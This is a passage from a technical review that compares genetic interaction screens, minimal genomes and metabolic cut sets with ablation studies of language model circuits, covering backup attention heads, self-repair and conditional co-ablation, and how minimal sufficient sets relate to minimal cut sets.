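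Kuzmin and colleagues looked only for negative three-way interactions, which are easier to distinguish from noise, and found 3,196. About two thirds overlapped with a pair interaction that the third mutation made worse. The other third connected genes that had shown no interaction in the corresponding pair tests. The similarity of a query's two gene profiles best predicted how many three-way interactions it had, with a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.23 for the strength of the genes' direct interaction. Pair data are a useful guide to promising triples, but a search limited to known interacting pairs would miss many three-way interactions. The study's sample was not limited in this way, since 74 of the 151 queries combined genes with little or no direct interaction.

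One query combined MDY2, a gene involved in inserting proteins into membranes, with MTC1, whose function was unknown. The single deletions interacted mainly with genes for cell polarity and the early stages of protein transport, while the double deletion also interacted with genes for copying and repairing DNA. Kuzmin and colleagues then found that the double mutant was unusually sensitive to hydroxyurea, a drug that interferes with DNA copying. They suspect that the transport defect affects DNA indirectly, so even a confirmed interaction does not show that the genes perform the same task.

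The average three-way interaction was about 25% weaker than the average pair interaction. Extrapolating to the whole genome, Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that there are around 100 times as many negative interactions among triples as among pairs. From detailed checks of one query, they also estimated that their screen missed about 40% of true interactions and that about 20% of its positive results were false.

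Kuzmin and colleagues' scoring formula also has a weakness. *Resolving discrepancies* calls it "chimeric" and compares it with a fully multiplicative score. Suppose three single mutants each have a fitness of 1, but each pair has a fitness of 0.5. The formula predicts an impossible fitness of 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 for the triple mutant, so even a dead triple mutant would score +0.5 and appear healthier than expected. If each pair interaction instead halves fitness, the prediction is 0.5³ = 0.125, and a dead triple mutant is worse than expected. The choice of expectation can therefore reverse the sign of a three-way interaction.

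### The minimal bacterial genome

Interactions among two or three genes limit how many genes a cell can lose together. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to reduce the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* to the genes it needs. The team relied partly on transposon mutagenesis, which inserts pieces of DNA at random positions. If cells survive with a piece inserted in a gene, that gene looks dispensable. The team's first design, based on biological knowledge and limited data of this kind, did not produce a living cell.

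Hutchison and colleagues attributed this failure to quasi-essential genes, which the cell can survive without but needs for robust growth. Removing many such genes can cause serious damage even with no epistasis. Ten deletions that each lower fitness by 10% would leave a fitness of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The neural network counterpart is a group of many attention heads that each contribute a small share of the margin.

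Redundancy was a separate obstacle, because a design based on single-gene tests may remove both members of a synthetic lethal pair. Kuzmin and colleagues note that the designers achieved a viable minimal genome only after resolving lethal interactions between individually nonessential genes. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* describes how the designers minimised the chromosome in eight segments before joining them. A reduced segment can work alongside seven intact ones but fail when another segment has lost a gene that compensated for its deletions.

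After three cycles of design and testing, the team had a living cell with 473 genes and a genome of 531,000 base pairs (the units of DNA), about half the original 1,079,000. This genome was smaller than that of any independently reproducing cell known in nature. *Trimming the genomic fat* reports that the cell divided about every 180 minutes, compared with 60 for the original. When the team published its results, nobody could assign a specific function to 149 of the genes, nearly a third of the total.

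Redundancy may leave even less room to shrink the genome in yeast. About 20% of yeast genes are individually essential, but Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that a minimal genome would need more than 70% of all yeast genes once interactions between pairs are included. They expect that if interactions among triples were also included, the cell would need almost the whole genome to grow without a substantial defect.

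### PARP inhibitors in BRCA-mutant tumours

Some cancer treatments exploit synthetic lethality. PARP enzymes help cells repair damaged DNA, including breaks in one of its two strands. The BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes support an accurate way of repairing breaks in both strands. People who inherit one faulty copy of either gene usually still have a working copy in their healthy cells, but their tumour cells have often lost it. A drug that inhibits PARP can then kill the tumour cells, while most healthy cells survive because they can still use BRCA-dependent repair.

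However, inhibiting PARP is not equivalent to deleting its gene. The inhibitor can trap the enzyme on the DNA, and the trapped enzyme obstructs copying. Some of the damage therefore comes from this obstruction, not just from the loss of the enzyme's normal work. Li and Janson draw the corresponding distinction for neural networks, between spoofing and deletion.

Yeast screens can suggest other drug targets. *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping predicts synthetic lethal interactions of FBXW7* took the strongest negative interactions from the 2016 map, with ε below −0.2, and replaced the yeast genes with their human counterparts. This gave 10,419 candidate interactions among 1,009 human genes. These predictions need testing in human cells. Similarly, when researchers use interactions in GPT-2 small to choose which parts of a larger model to ablate, they need to test those interactions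 in the larger model.

### Cut sets in metabolic networks

For some biological networks, researchers can calculate which joint removals would block a function. Klamt and Gilles introduced minimal cut sets for this purpose in 2004. They defined a cut set as a set of reactions whose removal makes a chosen target reaction impossible in any steady state, a definition that *Cellular Metabolic Network Analysis* repeats. A cut set is minimal if removing only part of it would not block the target reaction.

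*Exploiting the pathway structure of metabolism to reveal high-order epistasis* writes this as a condition on the reaction rates. Let the vector v contain the rate of every reaction, and let the matrix M record how much of each substance each reaction makes or consumes. A steady state satisfies Mv = 0, so that no substance accumulates or runs out, and v ≥ 0. If the target reaction j can run in the intact network, a set of reactions C is a cut set for j when

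v_C = 0 implies v_j = 0 for every steady state v.

A reaction is "k-essential" if it belongs to a minimal cut set of size k. A single-knockout screen finds only the 1-essential reactions.

In the earlier example with two routes, the minimal cut sets are {A1, B1}, {A1, B2}, {A2, B1} and {A2, B2}, each with one step from each route. Adding the duplicate A1′ doesn't change the two sets with A2, because both copies of A1 depend on that step. The other two become {A1, A1′, B1} and {A1, A1′, B2}. A1 therefore goes from 2-essential to 3-essential, so screening pairs would no longer detect it.

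To find such sets in general, researchers can list every minimal group of reactions that can run the target, then look for minimal sets that include at least one reaction from each group. *Minimal cut sets in metabolic networks* relates this calculation to fault trees, which engineers use to find combinations of faults that would make an industrial system fail. Researchers can also define cut sets for a neural network, but they can't work them out from its wiring in the same way, because nearly every component of a transformer can influence every later one. They have to use ablation to find which connections matter for a task.

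### What carries over

The most direct lesson is to state the expected joint effect, and the scale on which it applies, before measuring the actual effect. Otherwise, a large joint effect may only reflect several ordinary effects combined, as with the quasi-essential genes.

Screening from chosen queries also works for networks. Pairing each of ten query heads with every other head in GPT-2 small takes 1,385 joint ablations, instead of the 10,296 needed for all pairs, and still gives every head at least a partial profile. Queries with different roles should give more information than ten similar ones, and Kuzmin and colleagues used the same reasoning for their array. A query can also be a group of components. In conditional screening, a researcher ablates a known set first and then tests the remaining components.

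In yeast, genes whose loss did more damage tended to have more interactions, with a correlation of 0.73 in the 2010 screen. This suggests that heads with clear effects when ablated alone would make productive queries. But a researcher who used only those heads as queries could miss two heads that are perfect copies of each other, because ablating either one alone has no effect.

Profile similarity could help researchers group components by function. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the S-inhibition heads should have similar profiles because they all have negative interactions with the heads that help detect the repeated name. As in yeast, the method can miss two perfect copies, because they interact with each other but may have no other interactions to compare.

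### Where the comparison breaks down

Cells respond to a knockout in ways that a neural network cannot. Some mutations activate a checkpoint, a control that delays cell division and gives the cell time to correct other defects. A second mutation then does less harm than expected, so the pair has a positive interaction even if the genes have unrelated functions. Costanzo and colleagues found that genes involved in the cell cycle accounted for 30% of the positive interactions between essential genes. A growing population can also evolve, because cells with new mutations that compensate for the missing genes outgrow the others.

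A network's weights stay fixed during an ablation. Later components may receive different inputs and so produce different outputs, which is how self-repair occurs, but the network does not learn to compensate. Retraining a model after pruning is closer to what happens in an evolving population.

Most yeast screens also measure only growth, usually under one set of conditions. About 1,000 of the genes in the 2016 screen had few interactions, and Costanzo and colleagues expect that other conditions would reveal more. The result for a given pair can also depend on what is measured. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* describes an experiment on 150 yeast mutants that recorded the activity of many genes instead of growth. The most common result was "mixed epistasis", in which different sets of genes responded differently to the same double mutation.

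*Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) predicts which double and triple neuron ablations would impair the worm's movement. The paper notes that synthetic lethality always depends on the function under study, and a nervous system has many, so other combinations might impair other behaviours. A language model also has many behaviours, so an interaction on the IOI task need not appear on another task.

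Networks are easier to study in other respects. No two yeast colonies grow identically, so Kuzmin and colleagues ran each screen at least twice and still estimated substantial error rates. Repeating an ablation on the same prompt gives the same result, apart from small rounding differences, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of prompts and replacement values.

A researcher can also weaken a neural network component by any chosen amount, whereas geneticists have to rely on the partial mutants they can make, which vary in strength. One method that Costanzo and colleagues used to reduce the activity of essential genes lowered fitness by more than 5% in only a quarter of cases.

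*Structure is not mechanism* tests both full and partial suppression in DNABERT-2, a language model trained on DNA sequences. Removing one MLP component increased the model's loss by 0.022, and removing another increased it by 0.006. Removing both increased it by about 2.04, which is 2.01 more than the sum of the separate increases. At a partial suppression setting of 0.5, this excess, or interaction, was 0.05. If that setting halves each component's contribution, an interaction proportional to the product of the two reductions would fall to a quarter, or about 0.50. The measured value is about a tenth of that, which suggests that most of the damage appears only when the model loses nearly all of both components.

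The interaction also helped predict new results. *Structure is not mechanism* fitted two models to the effects of ablating components and tested them on held-out results. A model that gave each component a separate effect explained 58% of the variation. Adding a term for each of the 45 pairs raised this to 79%, and the largest term was for the same two components.

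## Removing a known group to find its backups

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three name movers at once, and to their surprise the margin fell by only 5%.

They had identified the name movers by path patching, which changes what a component sends only along chosen routes. Here they changed only what each head sends to the output without passing through another head, which gives the head's direct effect on the margin. When they repeated the measurement with the name movers ablated, several heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. They labelled eight of these as backups, taking every head with a direct effect above 2% that was not already in another group. They describe the 2% cut-off as arbitrary.

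The eight heads fall into three groups by their behaviour in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to the correct name and copy it, much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Heads 11.2 and 9.7 attend mainly to the repeated name. When the name movers were removed, both negative name movers suppressed the correct answer less, and 10.7 began to promote it. Part of the recovery therefore came from this weaker suppression rather than from new heads taking over the name movers' role.

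### The hand-over in numbers

Gong and colleagues measured the same hand-over again in 2026, using zero ablation and four samples of 96 prompts. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
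| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The model lost 2.52 logits of direct support and recovered about nine tenths of it. The backups supplied slightly less than half of the recovery, and the other 133 heads supplied the rest. Those 133 include the negative name movers, whose weaker opposition probably explains some of the recovery.

The effects of ablating whole groups fit this picture.

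| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects. Treating each of the two groups as one component gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Ablating the backups has an effect of 0.30 in the intact model and 1.02 once the name movers have been ablated.

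The name movers' joint effect is almost exactly the sum of their single effects. Ablating only these three heads, even all together, would therefore make them look minor and independent. The redundancy appears only when the backups are ablated too. Even with all 11 heads ablated, the model keeps a margin of 1.27, about half the original, so other parts of the network must still push the output toward the correct name.

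### Tests for completeness and minimality

The backups led Wang and colleagues to ask for more than faithfulness. Let F(C) be the average margin when every head outside the circuit C is ablated, let M be the whole model, and let C∖K be the circuit without the heads in K. Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. Completeness requires

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every K ⊆ C.

The circuit and the model must therefore behave similarly after losing the same set of heads, K. If K is empty, this is the faithfulness test. If K is the whole circuit, the test compares an empty circuit with the model minus the circuit, which is close to the simpler test of whether removing the circuit breaks the behaviour.

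A greedy pass over an OR gate can produce the circuit {B}, which fails this test. Removing K = {B} lowers the circuit's margin to 0 but leaves the model's at 3, a gap of 3.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways:

- **At random.** They drew ten subsets of the circuit uniformly.
- **By class.** They took all the heads with one role, such as all the name movers. If the model has redundant heads that the circuit lacks, it should cope with this loss better than the circuit does.
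- **Greedily.** They started from an empty K, drew ten random heads from the circuit at each step, and added the most damaging one. They repeated the search ten times and kept the five sets with the largest gaps.

The paper describes the greedy search as targeting the gap, but its printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own margin.

The gaps were small for the random sets and the head classes, but the greedy sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact margin, which shows that the 26-head circuit is incomplete. One of the greedy sets contains a previous-token head, two induction heads and two name movers. Wang and colleagues could not explain why such mixtures produce large gaps, and the result would have been hard to predict from the heads' roles.

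They also tested a smaller circuit that leaves out the backups and the negative name movers. Its margin differed from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it looks better on faithfulness alone. Under random and class-based knockouts, however, the model kept a much higher margin than the smaller circuit did, which exposed the circuit's weakness. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so its results did not distinguish the better circuit from the worse one.

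The minimality test checks for heads that do not belong. For every head v in the circuit, there must be some set K ⊆ C∖{v} for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

v has to matter after some other group K has been ablated. For v to be a backup, K must include the name movers. With those three heads ablated, the circuit's margin was 2.11. Ablating six more heads one at a time, and keeping each one ablated, lowered the margin to 1.88 (head 10.10), 1.65 (10.6), 1.49 (10.2), 1.37 (10.1), 0.95 (11.2) and 0.81 (9.7). Head 11.2 caused the largest drop, even though it mostly copies the wrong name in the intact model.

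This test is lenient, because the researcher may choose a different K for each head and needs only one that works. Wang and colleagues counted backups 9.0 and 11.9 as passing, although each changed the margin by just 0.04, about 1% of the intact margin, with the K chosen for it.

### How much of the damage later layers repair

The name mover results came from one small model and might not hold in others. *The Hydra Effect* tested for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, using 15 replacements each time.

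They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond. A layer that also supplies information to later layers should have a total effect at least as large as its direct effect. But for most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller.

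To find the reason, the researchers recorded how the direct effect of every later layer changed after each ablation. They found two kinds of compensation. In some cases, a later attention layer increased its support for the answer, as layer 20 did when they ablated attention layer 18. The paper is named for this response, after the Hydra, a mythical creature that grew new heads when it lost one. In other cases, late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the preferred answer lowered it by less. The researchers call this normal lowering erasure.

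At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the response to early ablations, while at layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from reduced erasure. The direct effect of layer 23 also explained 92% of the variance in the size of the response, though this doesn't mean the response restored 92% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. Dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favor networks that still work without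 it.

### Normalisation, other heads and MLPs

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead, and used ordinary text in place of one type of prompt. They resampled each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its own training data and repeated the experiment on several other models. They defined

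self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had supplied, so that ablating it improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, fits the data. The 70% from the factual prompts is an average for whole layers on one task, so it doesn't reliably predict the repair for any particular head.

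They divided the repair into the changes in later heads, the changes in later MLPs, and a remainder due to the final normalisation, which enlarges what is left when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. Let S be the normalisation scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it. With no other response,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the scale so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's contribution, even though no other component has replaced it. The effect appears in isolation in Pythia-1B, whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel. Only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads, and some of those heads still show self-repair.

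Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They looked at the 2% of tokens where each head contributes most, and limited the percentage on each token to between 0 and 100. Elsewhere they describe the same 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 1.0 and the model restores 0.6 of it, 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, or half of the repair. They advise readers to treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. They give no comparable overall share for heads or MLPs.

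In MLPs, much of the repair was traced to a few neurons. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the reason for the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The repairing neurons differ between prompts, so a researcher cannot expect to find one fixed set of backup neurons for a head. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

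Rushing and Nanda propose that attention heads handle some tasks like a list of unfinished jobs. An early component marks in the residual stream that a name has to be copied, the first capable head copies it, and that head's output also signals that the job is done. If this head is ablated, the job stays open and a later head does it. When they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which supports this idea. They also found that the backups copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. On this view, a backup is an ordinary name mover that is usually inactive because an earlier head has already copied the name. They note that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, which is evidence against a general version of the idea.

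### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing a group and measuring direct effects on the two names. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general procedure that does not need to know which tokens matter. The researcher supplies a known group S, such as the name movers, and then takes five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of every token in the vocabulary.
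2. Ablate each remaining head u alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole group S and record the new logits.
4. Keep S ablated, ablate each head u as well, and record how the logits change from those in step 3.
5. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew between step 2 and step 4.

The score needs a single number for the size of a change in thousands of logits. Let vᵢ be the change in token i's logit and pᵢ the probability that the intact model gives that token. The size of the change is

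E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ,

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. It is zero if every logit moves by the same amount, because such a shift leaves the probabilities alone. The score is then

growth(u) = E(effect of u with S ablated) − E(effect of u in the intact model).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Ablating u in the intact model lowers the first token's logit by 0.2 and doesn't change the second's, so the size is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0036. With S ablated, ablating u lowers the first token's logit by 1.0, so the size is 0.09. The growth is 0.0864. Because the score squares the logit changes, a change that is 5 times as large gives a size 25 times as large.

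Gong and colleagues prove two propositions about this design. The first is that a backup that is completely dormant in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that plays no part in the task. No score computed only from these measurements of each head can then distinguish the two. Their proof constructs a backup that behaves like one input of an OR gate.

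The second proposition states what the change in effect contains. The effect of u after S has gone, minus its effect in the intact model, equals the sum of all the interactions that involve u and at least one member of S. If S consists of A and B, this sum is

I(u,A) + I(u,B) + I(u,A,B),

where the last term is the three-way interaction. With three perfect copies, only the three-way term is not zero, so removing A and B reveals C at full strength. Removing A alone reveals nothing, so the known group has to include every other copy. The result is exact for logits and hence for the margin, but the growth score squares the changes before it compares them. Positive and negative interactions in the sum can also cancel.

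The procedure ablates each candidate twice, once alone and once together with S. For the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the name movers, this takes 282 runs, plus one with only the name movers ablated and one with the model intact. Each run covers all the prompts. Measuring each pair interaction separately and adding them up would take about twice as many runs and miss the three-way interactions. On one GPU with 48 prompts, the procedure took under six seconds for GPT-2 small and about six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

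### Recovering the documented backups

Gong and colleagues gave the procedure the three name movers and checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backups. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
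| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect with the name movers ablated, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

Subtracting the intact effect raises the result from 0.758 to 0.941. Without that subtraction, heads that matter in either state take up much of the top of the list. The exact choice of score matters less. Gong and colleagues got 0.938 with the best gradient method by subtracting its intact values from its values with the name movers ablated.

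Even with an AUC of 0.941, the ranking has errors near the top, where a researcher would notice them. The top eight heads include four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 include about six. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raises the AUC to 0.984 and puts all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept the subtraction because their second proposition applies to it and because a ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

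Gong and colleagues came close to the growth score with a measurement on the intact model. They correlated the size of each head's output with the size of the name movers' outputs across prompts, which gave an AUC of 0.93. The real backups are therefore detectable in the intact model, and finding these particular heads does not strictly require an ablation. The result is consistent with their first proposition, because the proposition covers records of one head at a time and a correlation compares two heads.

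The labels also favour any method that removes the name movers, because Wang and colleagues defined the backups by removing them. Ranking heads by the growth in their direct effect, which is nearly the original definition, scores 0.971. To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues built another reference set from heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads in this set are documented backups, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, are new. On this set, ranking by growth scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

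To test whether any large disturbance would produce the same ranking, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that most resembled the name movers in layer, damage to the margin and change in the output. Removing these groups gave an average AUC of about 0.40, worse than chance, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed. They also removed the name movers while holding the normalisation scale at its intact values. The AUC for the name movers rose to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth. In this case, rescaling had added noise to the ranking but did not cause most of the backups' response.

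### Testing whether the selected heads do the repair

A head may have a larger effect after the ablation without being responsible for the recovery. To test whether eight chosen heads were responsible, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and fixed those eight heads at their outputs from the intact run. The fixed heads still make their usual contribution but can't respond to the ablation, so any further drop in the margin measures how much their response added to the recovery.

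| Heads held fixed | Documented backups among them | Further drop in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Top 8 by growth | 4 | 0.90 |
| Top 8 by effect after ablation only | 1 | 0.03 |
| Random 8 | 0.25 on average | 0.27 |
| Top 8 by best gradient score | 0 | 1.36 |
| Top 8 by correlation with name movers | 3 | 1.97 |

Preventing the documented backups from responding triples the damage, from 0.28 to 0.85. Doing the same to the heads with the highest growth causes even more damage. But the heads selected by the gradient score caused a larger drop than either group, and none of them is a documented backup, so a large drop doesn't show that a head is a backup. For example, a negative name mover that is held fixed continues to oppose the correct answer at full strength, so the margin falls even though the head never took over the name movers' function.

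Gong and colleagues next added the top eight heads to a circuit without backups. They measured incompleteness by comparing how much margin the circuit and the whole model lose when the name movers go:

D(C) = |[F(M) − F(M∖S)] − [F(C) − F(C∖S)]|.

Adding the eight heads reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. Wang and colleagues' own circuit scored 0.30. This test is much easier than theirs because it uses one knockout instead of one for every subset. A circuit whose margin is too low by the same amount before and after the knockout would get a perfect D of 0 and still fail the original test.

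A simpler method, which chooses heads by their effect after the ablation without subtracting the intact effect, also does better on D, lowering it to 0.18. Gong and colleagues argue that this method finds heads with large effects that happen to balance the totals. To support this, they ablated the name movers with each selected group and compared the margin on every prompt with the margin after ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The average difference was 1.71 for the simpler method, 1.24 for random heads and 0.99 for the growth score. The growth score came closest, but 0.99 is still large relative to the intact margin of 2.57. The heads it selects only partly match the documented backups, both in membership and in effect.

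### Evidence from other mechanisms and models

No other task has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues constructed a target. For each candidate, they ablated a known group, held the candidate at its output from the intact model, and counted the further drop in performance as the amount that candidate repairs. They did this for four groups in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), with three kinds of prompt for each.

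The growth score's rank correlation with the measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but the correlations were weak. They averaged 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate-token heads, with an overall mean of 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). Even for the name movers, where the score recovers the documented backups well, it poorly predicts how much repair a typical head contributes. The ranking is useful for choosing candidate backups, but each candidate still needs its own test.

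Gong and colleagues tested eight larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. In each, they took the four strongest induction heads as the known group, added the ten heads with the highest growth, and ablated all 14. In every model, this did more damage on held-out sequences than adding ten random heads. But adding the next ten strongest induction heads did more damage than adding the high-growth heads in three of the eight models, and the best gradient score for the intact model did slightly better on average than the growth score.

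These results are also only indirect evidence of backups. The comparison measures the total damage from removing the enlarged group, and a head can add to that damage because it was already important before the known group was removed. Induction heads are a doubtful test case too, because Rushing and Nanda informally observed that these heads do not seem to undergo self-repair.

### Choosing the group to remove

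Conditional co-ablation starts from a known group and doesn't provide a way to find one. Ablating components one at a time is unreliable for this, because the components with the best backups look unimportant. Measuring direct effects is more promising when the group writes to the output, and Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way, using path patching. A group that acts earlier in the network may have almost no direct effect, so researchers have to find it by tracing back from later components.

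The known group can be incomplete if the redundancy is partial. The growth score reached an AUC of 0.94 with only one name mover supplied and 0.97 with two. The backups respond gradually, and their average effect on the margin rises from 0.046 in the intact model to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 with one, two and three name movers removed. Weakening the name movers without removing them also makes the backups respond, and it disturbs the network less than a full ablation.

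Including the wrong heads does more harm. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. This matters for repeated searches, in which a researcher adds the newly found heads to the known group and looks for backups of the backups. Each further round needs only about one run per remaining candidate, because the intact effects can be reused. But half of the top eight heads in the first round were not documented backups, and any that are unrelated to the task will make the next ranking less reliable.

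## Testing every subset of a small group

Conditional co-ablation gives a researcher a list of candidate components, and pair tests show how any two of them interact, but neither shows exactly which combinations the model can do without. If the list is short, the researcher can find out by ablating every subset. A group of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty set and the whole group, so a group of five takes 32 runs per prompt.

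*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested every subset of groups of five attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke chose each group because ablating its heads damaged performance on one kind of question more than on others. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single head accounted for most of the group's effect on arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, the effect on questions about digits, such as whether a number is odd, came from all five heads together. The same kind of data can also show which sets of components are enough to produce a behaviour and which sets eliminate the behaviour when ablated.

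### Five components, 32 subsets

A set of components is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else in the group is ablated. It is a minimal sufficient set if no proper subset (a smaller set made from its members) is sufficient. A set is a cut set if ablating all of it breaks the behaviour, and a minimal cut set if no proper subset is a cut set. A component is indispensable if every sufficient set contains it.

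In this example, the group has five components, a to e, and the behaviour needs c and either a or b. Components d and e have no effect on the behaviour, so each row of the table covers four subsets, one for each combination of d and e being present or absent.

| Intact among a, b and c | Number of subsets | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Fails |
| a | 4 | Fails |
| b | 4 | Fails |
| c | 4 | Fails |
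| a, b | 4 | Fails |
| a, c | 4 | Survives |
| b, c | 4 | Survives |
| a, b, c | 4 | Survives |

The behaviour survives with 12 of the 32 subsets. Two of these, {a,c} and {b,c}, contain no smaller sufficient set, so they are the minimal sufficient sets. The set {a,b,c} is also sufficient, but it is not minimal because removing either a or b leaves a sufficient set.

Reading the same table by which components were ablated gives the cut sets. Ablating c alone breaks the behaviour, so c is indispensable and {c} is a minimal cut set. Ablating only a or only b does not break it, so neither is indispensable. Ablating both does, which makes {a,b} the other minimal cut set. Components d and e appear in no minimal set of either kind.

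A researcher who ablates the components one at a time will find only c. Restoring them one at a time, with the other four ablated, has no effect, because c works only with a or b, and each of those works only with c. Even with both sets of results, the researcher can't distinguish a and b from the idle components.

### From one kind of set to the other

Monotonicity means that adding components to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. If this holds, a set is a cut set exactly when it contains at least one member of every minimal sufficient set.

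The proof has two cases, where K is the set of components that the researcher ablates. If K shares no component with some minimal sufficient set, that set stays intact, and by monotonicity the other remaining components do not break the behaviour, so K is not a cut set. If K shares a component with every minimal sufficient set, none of those sets stays intact. Every sufficient set contains a minimal one, so the remaining components are not sufficient and the behaviour breaks.

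In the example, the minimal sets that share a component with both {a,c} and {b,c} are {c} and {a,b}, which are the minimal cut sets. The relation also holds in reverse. The minimal sets that share a component with both {c} and {a,b} are {a,c} and {b,c}. A researcher with a complete list of one kind can therefore calculate the other without running the model again. It also follows that a component is indispensable exactly when ablating it alone breaks the behaviour.

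Reliability engineers use the same relation for machines, where they call minimal sufficient sets "minimal path sets". *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) includes a system whose minimal cut sets are {1,3}, {2,3} and {2,4}. Its minimal path sets, the minimal sets that share a component with every cut set, are {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}. Because {2,3} is on both lists, the system works with only components 2 and 3 and fails when both are removed. If this were a neural network, the circuit {2,3} would pass the usual test of faithfulness and the simple test of completeness, even though {1,2} and {3,4} also work and no single component is necessary.

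The relation also applies to the inputs of a classifier. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) connects the minimal sets of input values that guarantee a prediction with the minimal sets whose change could alter it. In a small example from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the only minimal set that guarantees the prediction is {2,3}, so changing feature 2 or feature 3 alone can alter the prediction.

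Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a version for circuits and use it when the list of cut sets is incomplete. Under monotonicity, every sufficient set contains a member of every cut set, so the size of the smallest set that shares a member with each known cut set is a lower bound on circuit size. They looked for cut sets of up to three components in small image classifiers. Some of the circuits they had found with a greedy pass matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists in those cases.

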